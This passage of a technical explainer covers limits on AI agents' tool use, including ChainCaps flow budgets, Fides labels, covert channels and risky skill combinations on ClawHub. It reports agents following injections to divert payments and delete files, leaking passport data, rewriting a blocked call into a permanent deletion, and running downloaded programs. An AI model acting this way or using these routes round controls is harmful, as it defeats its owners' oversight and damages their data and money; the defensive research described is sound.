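A 1.0% attack success rate indicates how likely attacks like those in the test are to succeed, but not how much harm a successful one could do. Attackers can also try many times and keep what works. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Encouragingly, when Shi and colleagues tested attacks designed to get around Progent, the success rate rose only slightly.

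Showing that rules cap the severity of harm requires an argument that covers every call they permit. The final rules in the Progent example are short enough to make that argument. The agent may search for one email, read the 20 most recent ones, look up a Slack name, and post on Slack to the user. If the tools do only what their descriptions say, the worst direct result is a flood of messages or a false summary in the user's own Slack, and nothing goes to anyone else. This holds for any number of permitted calls in any order, and nobody has to run an attack to establish it.

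An analyst can make this argument before the run only if the rules can't later be loosened to permit more calls. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals. If the owner refuses every request to expand that set, the first rules limit the agent's calls for the whole run. If software approves every request, the agent could end up able to make any call that no fixed rule forbids. The 1.0% attack success rate comes from the second setting, which has no useful cap on the agent's calls.

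Test scores can also miss harm done through permitted calls. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the system cut attack success from more than 44% to zero for two models. But injections still diverted payments to people the user had paid before, and the score did not count these payments. In nine workspace tests, the agent deleted things on the attacker's orders. In a travel test, it emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, which the written policy did not forbid.

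The score can also overstate how often attacks succeed, because AgentDojo sometimes counts an attempted call as a success. *NOMOS* reports an official attack success rate of 10.5% for one model on the Slack tasks, although the checks had let no malicious call through.

*Bounded Agents*, which gives each agent a damage budget, uses a test that is closer to what a severity cap requires. The test inserts the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. It therefore measures only the enforcement, not the model's good behaviour. It still covers only the attacks in the test set, so the analyst has to consider the rest.

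Rules that apply to each tool call separately don't limit the total, just as a limit on each purchase doesn't cap overall spending. A series of individually permitted steps can still leak data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limiting totals across calls and enforcing limits while the agent runs as the main unsolved problems in the field.

### Jobs whose permissions nobody can list

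All of these defences work best when an agent has a clear job and well-described tools, but many people want agents for work that is hard to specify in advance. Someone who asks an agent to organise a house move cannot say beforehand which companies it will need to contact, which forms it will fill in or what it will have to pay. If the owner permits too little, the agent gets stuck, but permitting everything it might need hardly limits it.

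Agents that operate a computer screen are even harder to limit. A call to an email tool includes a recipient, which a rule can check. A click specifies only a screen position, and clicking the same position may open a message at one moment and delete it at the next. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent does not cover such agents, and they suggest restricting clicks to one part of the screen. That would keep the agent inside one application, but it would not limit what the agent does there.

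One reply is to set limits for each task instead of for the agent's whole life. An agent may need email on Monday and the bank account on Tuesday, but it seldom needs everything at once. Progent sets these limits automatically and can allow more as the task becomes clearer. Each added permission raises the cap on harm, so the limit is only as reliable as the person or program that approves the additions. Refusing all additions avoids this problem but blocks work. In the to-do list example, the agent could find the email but do nothing else, because the first rules allow only that.

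Another reply is to permit a broad tool but limit its arguments. The agent organising a house move could be allowed to email any removal company but not attach files, or to pay any company up to $100. This is much better than having to choose between full email access and none. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that removes whole tools and ignores arguments. That defence blocked more useful work and let more attacks through than Progent did.

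When an agent works by clicking on a screen, its owner can limit the login and the payment card it uses. The website enforces the login's permissions whatever the agent clicks, and a prepaid card limits spending to its balance. These limits are coarser than rules on individual tool calls, but enforcing them doesn't require anyone to interpret the screen.

The cost in blocked work can be large. Besides the losses in the *ATrust* test, there are several other measurements:

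- *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL completed only 7 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its policies switched on. TypeGuard, a different system with similar policies, fell from 15 tasks to 8.
- In *aiAuthZ*, a strict list of approved payees cut task completion without an attack from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new.
- When Iyer and Babu set the penalty for risk too low, their software found no safe route for half of the tasks that needed a risky tool, and the agent failed them.

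Better design can recover some of this lost work, as Iyer and Babu did by raising the penalty until the software took the longer, authorized route. Other losses follow directly from the limit. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must pay a bill saved in a file. If data from an untrusted file may not determine who gets paid, the agent can't do this unless a person confirms the payee.

Whether enforcing a limit is worth it depends on the job. In an invented example, a company's agent pays 40 invoices a day from an account that holds $20,000. The company lets the agent pay only existing suppliers. Two invoices a day come from new suppliers, and an employee spends five minutes checking each, so the rule takes ten minutes of staff time a day. The agent can still pay out the whole $20,000 by mistake, but only to firms the company knows, which will probably return most of it. If the company also limits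 unchecked payments to $1,000 a day, the most the agent can wrongly pay out in a day falls by 95%. But an employee must then check every invoice beyond the first $1,000, which may be most of the work the company bought the agent to do.

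## A salary summary sent outside: permitted steps that add up to a leak

An office agent preparing a pay summary reads a spreadsheet of the company's salaries, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes the two together and emails the result to a distribution list. The company has permitted each of these calls, and each tool works as it should, but the email contains salary data that the company wanted to keep internal. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *ChainCaps* and call the failure "permission laundering".

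This kind of leak can happen without an attacker or a broken rule, and it doesn't seem to be rare. Jiang and colleagues cite a testing tool, ChainFuzzer, that found 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities across 19 of 20 real agent applications.

### Why a cap for each tool misses the leak

As with the support agent's records and email, none of these tools discloses a salary on its own. An analyst who assesses each tool separately therefore concludes that no salary can be disclosed, even though the agent can read the salaries in the spreadsheet and send them to the whole list.

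A careful analyst would instead assume that everything the agent can read may reach everyone it can write to. This gives a valid but high limit on the possible harm. The obvious way to lower that limit is to take away a tool. Another way is to control where data may go, so that the agent keeps both the spreadsheet and the email tool but nothing from the spreadsheet can leave by email.

### From Lampson to Fides

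Computer scientists have worked on this problem for over fifty years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without letting the program pass the data to its owner. Access rules don't solve this, because the program needs the data to do its job. Lampson also pointed out that a customer who gets wrong results has evidence for a complaint, while a leak generally leaves no sign. One of his rules was that any program a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it.

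Three years later, Denning expressed this mathematically in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Every piece of data has a security class, and a relation states which classes may flow into which. A result computed from several inputs gets the least restrictive class that is still at least as restrictive as each input's. Denning showed that if each step obeys the flow relation, every sequence of steps does too. Ordinary permissions lack this property, which is how four permitted calls could end in a leak. Denning described the difference as one between the right to access information and the right to disseminate it.

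In one of Denning's examples, a database holds a list of names and a list of salaries, and the model can control the names, the salaries and the matched pairs separately. But anyone who may receive both lists may also receive the pairs, since they could match the lists themselves. To assess the full harm, an analyst has to consider together everything that may reach the same person, even if each item is harmless alone.

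Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* used the model to check a program before it runs. Most agents have no program to check, because the language model chooses each step during the run (CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance, is an exception). The classes therefore have to stay attached to the data as the agent works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that does this. Fides can label a document with the set of people who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

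### The ChainCaps rule

ChainCaps also combines sets by intersection, but its sets contain destinations. A destination is an operation with a scope, such as writing files in one folder or sending web requests to one site. Permission for a wide scope includes every narrower scope inside it. Each value has a set of destinations it may still reach, which Jiang and colleagues call its budget and write as B.

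A proxy, which sits between the agent and its tools as Progent does, keeps track of the budgets. Data from a source o starts with the budget that the owner has assigned to that source:

B(v) = Init(o)

When a tool t turns the values x₁ to xₖ into a new value y, the proxy calculates

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is the tool's own limit on where its output may go. An owner could use it, for example, to restrict a tool that adds its own confidential material. Before any call with an outside effect, the proxy works out which destination the call requires. It allows the call only if that destination is in the budget of every value that contributed to the call.

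In the paper's version of the salary example, the agent may only display the salaries to the user. Suppose the industry figures may go anywhere and the summarizing tool sets no limit of its own.

| Step | Value | Where it may go |
|---|---|---|
| Read the spreadsheet | Salaries | The user's screen |
| Fetch the industry figures | Industry figures | The user's screen, email, the web |
| Summarize both | Summary | The user's screen |
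| Email the summary | Summary | The call requires email, so the proxy blocks it |

The user can still read the summary on the screen. Rewording it or adding more public data won't let the agent email it, because intersecting the sets of allowed destinations never adds a destination.

The proxy can't detect which parts of the model's context (all the text it is working from) influenced a particular sentence. ChainCaps therefore keeps one budget for the whole context and narrows it whenever the model reads something restricted. Once the agent has read the salaries, it can't email a colleague, even about something unrelated. A web request can carry data out in its address, so the owner may also count fetching a page as sending. In that case, the agent would have to get the industry figures before it opens the spreadsheet.

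### The non-amplification theorem

Suppose ChainCaps allows a call that requires destination d, and nobody has approved an exception. The theorem states that every source behind the call had d in its initial budget:

d ∈ Init(o), for every source o that contributed to the call

The proof is by induction along the chain, starting from each source's initial budget. Each input's budget is among the sets intersected to form a derived value's budget, so the derived budget can't contain a destination that any input's budget lacks. The last value's budget therefore lies within the initial budget of every source it was derived from. The proxy allows the call only if d is in that last budget, so d must be in every source's initial budget.

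A severity cap therefore doesn't depend on the length or order of the chain. With 20 sources and 5 destinations, an analyst has to check 100 pairs rather than the unlimited number of sequences an agent might try. If the spreadsheet's budget leaves out email and the theorem's assumptions hold, the cap on salary disclosure by email is zero.

The owner can still approve an exception, known as declassification. ChainCaps does this with a signed token that works once, for one call and the specific data it draws on. The theorem doesn't cover such a call, so the cap then also depends on whoever signs the tokens.

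### The experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks, of which 56 were attacks and 26 were ordinary work such as writing reports and looking up files. They ran every task three times with each of five models, with and without the proxy. They counted an attack as successful if restricted data reached a destination outside its source's budget, or if the agent used the data to authorize a call to such a destination.

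| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Without ChainCaps, every model completed all the ordinary tasks. The researchers chose tasks that focus on this kind of failure, so the 25% to 68% range is not an estimate for everyday office work.

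Some attacks succeeded despite the theorem, and most of these involved steps that the proxy couldn't fully inspect. For example, an agent might write a script that runs later, or pass data between commands in a shell, the program that runs typed commands. The proxy detects one call to the shell but not what happens inside it. Jiang and colleagues think closing this gap needs enforcement at a lower level, in the operating system or the network.

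They also replayed recorded attacks against a simplified version of Fides. On the GPT-5.1 recordings, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% and the simplified version blocked 16.1%. This comparison seems unfair to the real Fides, which also supports sets of readers, because the simplified version gave each value a single secrecy label. It is better evidence for using sets instead of single labels. Ten kinds of destination can be combined in 1,024 ways, and a single-label system would need a label for each combination, while a set needs only ten yes-or-no entries.

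### Who writes the descriptions

ChainCaps takes the initial budgets and the tools' limits from descriptions that somebody has to write, called manifests. Jiang and colleagues compared three levels of quality:

| Descriptions | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The percentages of attacks blocked match 11, 10 and 3 out of 11, so this test may have been small. The drop is still large, and the naive descriptions let most attacks through while stopping half of the legitimate work.

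As in the PocketOS case, the proxy enforces the budget that someone wrote, which may differ from the one they meant. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) examines one such error, a confidential source whose budget is too wide. The theorem doesn't help, because the initial budget already includes the wrong destination, and later steps remove it only if some tool's own limit happens to exclude it. *SPA* (2026) more generally criticizes systems with detailed policies for each tool, because their guarantees depend on every policy being correct and complete, whereas older systems relied on one uniform rule.

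ChainCaps includes a program that checks descriptions for common mistakes, such as a scope that covers everything or a source with no description. If a tool has no description, the proxy looks for keywords in its name and documentation, and blocks the call if the tool seems to send or change something. In the researchers' collection, this keyword search found every tool with an outside effect but also flagged many harmless ones. Neither check would reliably catch a tool whose maker has hidden what it does.

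### Labels that only tighten

ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a harder set of ordinary tasks, far more than the 96% to 100% completion rates would suggest. Resetting the context's budget between tasks cut this to 20%. A reset is safe only if the model no longer has access to the restricted text. Otherwise, the agent could read the salaries in one task and email them in the next.

Restrictions build up like this in any system where they can only tighten, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied whether a better arrangement of agents could prevent it. They simulated teams of agents on random tasks, without any language model, and measured the share of tool calls that introduced or ran under a high-sensitivity label. That share fell when agents could pass data to each other directly,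 when there were more agents, and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. But more direct links meant more connections to monitor, and no arrangement removed the problem. Gregory and colleagues conclude that some form of declassification is necessary.

Fides reduces label creep by hiding data from the model that plans the work. If an email would tighten the context's label, the planning model sees only a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. As in CaMeL, a second model without tools can read the hidden text, and the owner can restrict its answer to yes or no. GPT-4o completed 93.3% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks with no policy, 20.0% when Costa and colleagues enforced labels on an ordinary agent, and 47.6% with Fides. On the travel tasks, the ordinary agent with labels did better than Fides (73% against 41%), partly because GPT-4o often misused the placeholders.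 The researchers checked the results by hand and found that no real attack had succeeded against either the ordinary agent with labels or Fides.

In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) use a policy to define how an agent may recover after a block, so that the agent can continue the job. They report that agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of the work, and that no attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

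Another way to avoid false blocks is to look for the confidential data itself. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scans each call for protected values, including encoded copies, and also tracks recorded paths between data and tools. An email about lunch would pass the scan, but the salary summary might too, because paraphrases, translations and fragments can get past it, as the researchers acknowledge. So the owner has to choose between treating everything the agent writes as salary data and risking that some reworded salary data gets through.

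### Leaks that carry no data

Some leaks, which Denning called implicit flows, involve no copying. In a program with the line "if a = 0 then set b to 0", someone who sees b afterwards may learn something about a, even though nothing copied a into b. Agents can leak information the same way. Suppose an agent reads confidential emails and creates a calendar event only if one of them asks for a meeting. Anyone who can see the calendar learns whether there was a request, even if the event contains no text from the email.

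Fides guarantees only what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers data the agent passes along but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. They think blocking these implicit flows would be too restrictive, because it would essentially mean forbidding any call with a publicly visible effect after the agent uses a tool that may read secrets. ChainCaps doesn't model hidden channels either.

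Each visible choice reveals little, but twenty yes-or-no choices are enough to reveal a salary below $1 million to the exact dollar. Even refused calls can serve as signals. Denning described a program that passes on a number by attempting that many forbidden operations, which the program's owner then counts in the log.

Lampson had already listed such channels. A program could encode data in the bill for its services, or in how heavily it used the computer. He thought that making a system trustworthy would require listing and blocking every channel, but that there was probably no rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner found that closing the covert channels seemed to slow the system down unreasonably.

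Lampson's less demanding suggestion was to accept some leakage and limit how much information a channel can carry. An agent's owner could limit the number of outside calls per run and the choices available in each. That would cap a leak through those choices at a few characters of text, which would reveal little of a long report but could still expose a password.

### What a flow limit does not protect

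A cap on where data can go does not limit what an agent can destroy, since deleting the salary spreadsheet sends no salaries anywhere. ChainCaps can treat deletion as a destination, but it then checks where the call's contents, such as the file name, came from, and not what the company would lose. If the file name came from the user's own request, that check gives the proxy no grounds to block the deletion. *AGATE* (2026) describes a run in which a rule about data origins blocked a call, and the agent then rewrote the parameters and called a simulated tool for permanent deletion.

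Fides does part of this job with a second kind of label, which records whether data comes from a trusted source. Its policy allows an important action only if no untrusted data influenced the choice. This stops a prompt injection from triggering a deletion, but it doesn't stop the model from making a mistake with trusted data. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if there is a suspicious transaction. Fides had hidden the transaction's description, so the model judged by the amount alone and changed the password. AgentDojo counted this as a success, and the change broke no rule, but the model would presumably have done the same for a legitimate payment of that size.

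Limiting changes requires a separate check on the effects of each call. PACE compares what a call would do with what the user's request authorizes. Li and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time in 1,167 paired cases and found that this check accounted for most of the security gain. The version they tested can restore some blocked calls, so it is looser than the one their strictest guarantee covers.

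A flow rule might have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the agent took a token from an unrelated file and sent it to Railway. But the rule would have protected only the token, and an agent already logged in through Railway's command-line program could have deleted the same database volume without reading any secrets.

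## A registry of add-ons: safe parts that make an unsafe set

In the salary example, one company chose the tools and could describe each of them. Many agents also run add-ons that strangers have published. These add-ons, which developers call skills, are written instructions, often with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a job such as sending invoices or managing a calendar. ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. An agent can normally use all the skills a user has installed in the same session.

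Security researchers have mostly responded by scanning skills one at a time. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured what this misses using SkillReact, their method for finding pairs of skills that each pass a safety check but fail it together.

### 211,575 pairs

The researchers tried to download all 5,128 skills on ClawHub but obtained 1,520. Faults in their own download software explain many of the failures they logged, but the researchers can't be sure that the missing skills resemble the ones they obtained.

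They then searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities: reading files, writing files, sending data over the network, accepting network connections, reading environment settings, starting programs, using credentials and looking up system information. Ten combinations of these were forbidden. For example, a skill that can read files and send data could leak the files. A skill that can access the network, write files and start programs could act as a "dropper", which downloads a program and runs it.

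By this test, 869 skills had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 are called "safe" here only because they passed, and a skill can pass and still be malicious or badly written. These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs. The researchers pooled the capabilities of each pair and found a forbidden combination in 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%. Almost 72% of the flagged pairs combined reading files with sending data, two abilities that are common and useful separately.

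### From 22.25% to about 4%

The 22.25% is a ceiling because the search was deliberately broad. It matched words in the documentation as well as code, so a skill described as needing "no API keys" could count as using credentials. When a language model relabelled 50 of the skills, its labels agreed only slightly with the search (an average score of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also assumed that nothing separates the skills at run time, although some systems isolate them or ask the user to confirm risky steps.

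This ceiling applies only to the ten combinations and the eight capabilities. The search could have missed a capability that a skill's maker disguised, and the list may leave out a harmful combination.

To estimate how many flags were real, Wang and colleagues drew 200 examples, each a pair that matched one forbidden combination, with 20 examples per combination. Two language models judged every example, and then a person made the final decision, upholding 39 of the 200. After weighting each combination by how often it occurred, they estimate that 18.2% of such matches are real risks (95% confidence interval, 11.3% to 27.4%).

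The 18.2% is a share of matches, not of pairs, and one pair can match several combinations. The 47,075 flagged pairs (22.25% of all pairs) produced 78,878 matches. If 18.2% of those matches are real, there are about 14,356 real matches. Every risky pair has at least one, so there can be at most about 14,356 risky pairs, or 6.78% of all pairs. If 18.2% of flagged pairs are risky, the total is about 8,600, or 4.05% of all pairs. It could be lower still, because real matches may cluster in the same pairs. These estimates all depend on the same 200 judgements.

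Those judgements are fairly weak evidence. The only human auditor saw the models' verdicts before deciding and never overruled them in the 159 cases where the models agreed. The most common combination, reading files and sending data, accounts for 43% of all matches, but the audit confirmed only 2 of its 20 examples. One more confirmed example would have raised the 18.2% by about two percentage points.

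The 18.2% figure is probably also too low if the goal is to cap severity. The auditor could reject a match because one of the capabilities was missing, or because both were present but no plausible workflow would lead to harm. Only a missing capability limits what the agent could do. The second reason is a judgement about how the agent is likely to behave, and a cap isn't supposed to depend on that.

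The 4% rate applies to each pair, so the risk grows as a user installs more skills. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so ten drawn at random from the 651 would contain about 1.8 risky pairs on average. Users don't choose at random, though, and few would stick to the 651. Based on the same broad search, ten skills drawn from all 1,520 would almost certainly include at least one that has a forbidden combination by itself. Pairs therefore matter most to careful users who already reject such skills.

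### Reach and use

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would use a dangerous combination. They took 13 pairs of skills, each with the combined capabilities of a dropper and all including the same popular note-taking skill, and directly asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to download a program and run it. Haiku tried in all 39 trials, issuing commands for both steps in 36 and only for the download in the other three. The researchers counted the commands Haiku issued and did not check whether any program was actually downloaded or run.

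Results varied by model in a cleaner repeat with three of the pairs and nine trials per model. Haiku issued the full sequence every time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, and Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused in one. Six models from other companies received the same request but had no tools, so the researchers scored only their written answers. Three complied fully in all nine trials, and one did so in only one trial.

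These results alone don't show that the pair of skills made any difference. The researchers therefore kept the request the same and changed which skills were installed, using the six models from other companies:

| Skills installed | Answers that complied, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| Only the note-taking skill | 12 |
| Only its partner | 11 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 |
| The dropper pair | 11 |

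Compliance was highest with no skills, so the dangerous pair did not raise it. The explicit request and the model's own tendency to comply explained the behaviour. This control did not include Haiku, so the pairs might still have mattered for that model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a set of skills determines which capabilities an agent can reach, while the model determines whether the agent uses them. In terms of the severity cap, the installed skills affect C, and how readily the model uses those capabilities affects P(F).

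But the skills may not have added much reach in these tests either. The Claude models had a tool for running shell commands, and the researchers had switched off the usual permission checks. Even with no skills installed, an agent set up like that can download and run a program. Anyone working out a severity cap for an agent with add-ons therefore has to count the agent's built-in tools first. If those tools already allow everything, removing a skill does not lower the cap.

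### When nobody asks for the harm

Users rarely ask openly for a harmful action. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, June 2026) tested what happens when the request is ordinary. All of the experiments used imitation systems, and a trial counted as harmful only if something in the imitation system changed.

One experiment paired a skill that finds things, such as files or devices, with a skill that changes them. Across 150 cases and nine models, the harmful outcome occurred in none of the trials with only the finding skill, 1.4% of those with only the changing skill, and 33.6% of those with both. The single-skill rates are low partly because a trial counted only if the second skill acted on something the first had found. A more informative result is that explicitly telling the models to use both skills in sequence raised the rate only to 35.9%. Most of the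 models that combined the skills did so without being told to.

Individual models varied widely around the average. With both skills and an ordinary request, the rate was 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 48.1% for GPT-5.5, 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Opus 4.5.

Another experiment involved a skill that reviews other skills but cannot install anything. The researchers gave five models 401 chances each to install something harmful. The models did so in 1.10% of trials without a review, and in 83.89% when the reviewing skill had first produced an endorsement. Even Opus 4.6 went from zero to 25.19%. Opus 4.5 went from zero to 100%, although it had almost never combined the finding and changing skills harmfully, which suggests that a model that resists one kind of combination may not resist another.

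The reviewing skill had authority without permission. A list of its permissions would contain nothing dangerous, yet its output largely determined what the agent installed. SkillReact might not flag it either, because giving an opinion is not one of the eight capabilities.

Xie and colleagues found a weaker effect when agents had to approve or reject risky requests in areas such as finance and personnel. Ten models approved 15.7% of the requests after reading unrelated material, 27.0% after related material, and 34.0% after a skill had assessed the request favourably without giving permission. Kimi-K2's approval rate rose from 47.3% to 88.4%, while GPT-5.4 became slightly stricter. Ordinary related text was enough to raise approvals, so part of the increase did not come from combining skills.

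*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 560 pairs of real skills from public registries, selected because their combined abilities could cause one of eight kinds of harm. About 98% of the selected skills passed each of three commercial or public scanners. When the prompt helped connect the two skills, the unmodified pairs caused the harm in 27.9% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model.

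With a neutral prompt, the selected pairs caused harm in 17.0% of trials and randomly chosen pairs in 3.1%. The choice of skills therefore seems to matter a good deal when the prompt is neutral, which qualifies the finding that a dangerous pair makes no difference. When the prompt openly asks for harm, the request may matter so much that the choice of skills has little visible effect. The 3.1% is the share of trials in which harm occurred, so it doesn't confirm SkillReact's 4.05%, which is the share of pairs that could cause harm.

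### What no general method can decide

These experiments show only what some models did with some pairs. Setting a severity cap requires knowing everything an agent could bring about, and computer scientists asked fifty years ago whether anyone can calculate that.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer system as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is a file or other object, and each cell lists what that user or program may do with that object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. One command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it, and another might add a column by creating a new file. The "safety" problem is to determine whether any sequence of commands can give a particular user a particular right.

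No procedure can answer this correctly for every protection system. *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein 2005) outlines the proof. It builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. The table serves as the machine's memory, and the commands carry out its steps. The designer can arrange for a user to gain the forbidden right exactly when the imitated program stops. A procedure that solved the safety problem for every system could therefore also determine whether any given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

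The result rules out a method that works for every system, but analysts can still settle the question for many particular ones. Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is decidable in restricted cases, such as when each command makes only one elementary change to the table. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected an error in the proof of how hard this case is.

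The imitation also needs unlimited space, which the table can provide only if someone can create new users, programs or objects. Otherwise the table has finitely many possible states, and a computer could in principle check them all. An agent that can start sub-agents, issue keys or install skills for itself is therefore harder to analyse than one that can't, even if both begin with the same permissions.

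### Rules simple enough to calculate

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, complained that people called systems secure without proof and that attackers broke into them within hours. They blamed simple protection rules that "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways". They avoided the general problem by choosing a small, fixed set of rules for which anyone can calculate the answer. Their approach became known as the take-grant model.

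The model is a diagram in which an arrow from one item to another shows a right. Besides ordinary rights such as read and write, there are two special ones:

- If an agent has the "take" right over a build server, and the server can write to the production database, the agent can take that right and write to the database too.
- If an agent has the "grant" right over a reporting tool, it can pass the tool any right that the agent itself holds.

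The model's last two rules allow a program to create a new object and to remove a right. Deciding whether someone can ever obtain a given right takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, even if programs can create objects without limit.

However, the model can describe only systems that follow those rules. It has no natural way to express a condition such as "only if a manager agrees". *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, concluded that analysts can use the model to find security flaws in existing systems, but only with extensions to the model.

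An agent's owner has a similar choice. A reliable cap may be impossible to calculate if the agent can combine tools, pass on keys and create helpers in any way. Allowing only a few simple kinds of transfer can make the calculation quick, but the agent will be able to do less.

### A closure worked by hand

Take-grant tracks rights, but skills combine into new abilities that nobody has granted as a right. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a procedure for calculating these. It needs a list of capabilities and a list of rules, each of which states that an agent with all of certain capabilities also gains another. Starting from the agent's own capabilities X, the procedure repeats one step:

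X₀ = X

Xᵢ₊₁ = Xᵢ plus everything that a rule adds when Xᵢ contains all of its requirements

The procedure stops when a step adds nothing new. The final set is called the closure of X, and the agent is safe if this set contains nothing forbidden.

For example, let capability A be reading a company's private files, B be sending data to outside addresses, and C be getting private files to an outsider. (C is a capability here, not the severity cap.) C is forbidden, and the only rule is that A and B together give C.

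| Starting set | First step | Second step | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The rule also needs B, so nothing changes | None | A, which is safe |
| B | The rule also needs A, so nothing changes | None | B, which is safe |
| A and B | The rule applies and adds C | Nothing new | A, B and C, which is unsafe |

An inspector who checked a skill with only A and a skill with only B would correctly pass both, but an agent with both skills would still be unsafe. This happens because some rules need more than one capability. If every rule needed only one, the closure of two skills combined would be the union of their separate closures, and checking skills one at a time would be enough.

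Real cases take more steps. In one of Spera's examples, a travel agent starts with two capabilities: understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. It reaches twelve capabilities in five steps through eight rules. The last capability, a discounted package, requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote, none of which the agent had at the start.

To Spera's knowledge, the theorem is the first formal proof that safe sets of AI capabilities can combine into an unsafe one. Spera acknowledges that the underlying fact is "not a new mathematical observation". It was already known in logic programming, and security researchers have spent decades studying attacks that combine privileges. Spera claims to have made this fact usable for agents, with a procedure whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the rules.

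Spera calls a set of capabilities "minimal unsafe" if it is unsafe but becomes safe when any one capability is removed. An analyst can check this quickly by running the closure procedure once on the whole set and once with each capability left out. Spera's claim that this check is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, therefore looks mistaken. Listing every minimal unsafe set can still take very long, because there may be an enormous number of them. But checking a particular agent doesn't require that list, only one run of the closure procedure on everything the agent has installed.

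The evidence from practice is modest. Of 900 recorded runs from two public collections, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that such steps are common in ordinary work, but the figure doesn't measure how often they lead to harm. An automatic method produced most of the labels for the larger collection, and results for two more collections were still pending. A provisional patent covers the procedure, so Spera may have a commercial interest in it.

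### The rules somebody has to write

The closure procedure uses only the rules it is given. If nobody has written a rule that A and B together give C, the closure of A and B is just A and B, and the agent appears safe. The list of rules is unfinished, like the list of hazards in risk analysis.

An extra rule can only make the closure larger, so it may raise a false alarm but can't hide a danger, while a missing rule makes the closure smaller and may hide one. An analyst who wants a reliable cap should therefore write broad rules and accept some false alarms. The rule "Anything that can read files and anything that can send data may together leak the files" is crude, but it covers leaks that nobody has imagined. SkillReact consists of ten rules of this kind, and the gap between 22.25% and about 4% gives some idea of how many false alarms they produce.

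Three of those ten rules forbid combinations of three capabilities, and each of these combinations contains a pair that another rule forbids. A dropper, for example, needs to write files and start programs, and that pair is already forbidden as a possible permanent backdoor. Any unsafe set of skills must therefore contain an unsafe skill or an unsafe pair, so checking each skill and each pair is enough, however many skills a user installs. This would no longer be true if someone added a forbidden combination of three capabilities that contained no forbidden pair.

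Wang and colleagues propose a check that runs whenever a user installs a skill. It adds the new skill's capabilities to those of the skills already installed and looks for any forbidden combinations this creates. It blocks the installation if a combination is critical and warns the user if it is less serious. The check takes less than a millisecond. To serve as part of a severity cap, it would also have to include the agent's built-in tools. It also ignores combinations the agent already has, so a user who accepts a dangerous skill gets no further warnings about that danger.

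Good rules don't help if the capabilities assigned to each skill are wrong. SkillReact identifies those capabilities with a text search, and a dishonest author can word the text to hide them. Enforcing the stated capabilities would be safer. If the system blocks network access for every skill that doesn't declare it, an author who leaves it out of the description loses that access instead of evading the check.

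### An agent that approves access it does not have

Agents can combine capabilities just as skills can. Spera's rule for a group is to pool everything the agents can do and calculate one closure. The rule is cautious because it assumes that all of them may cooperate, but in a company with hundreds of agents it would probably flag almost everything. Parisel also considers which agents can influence which.

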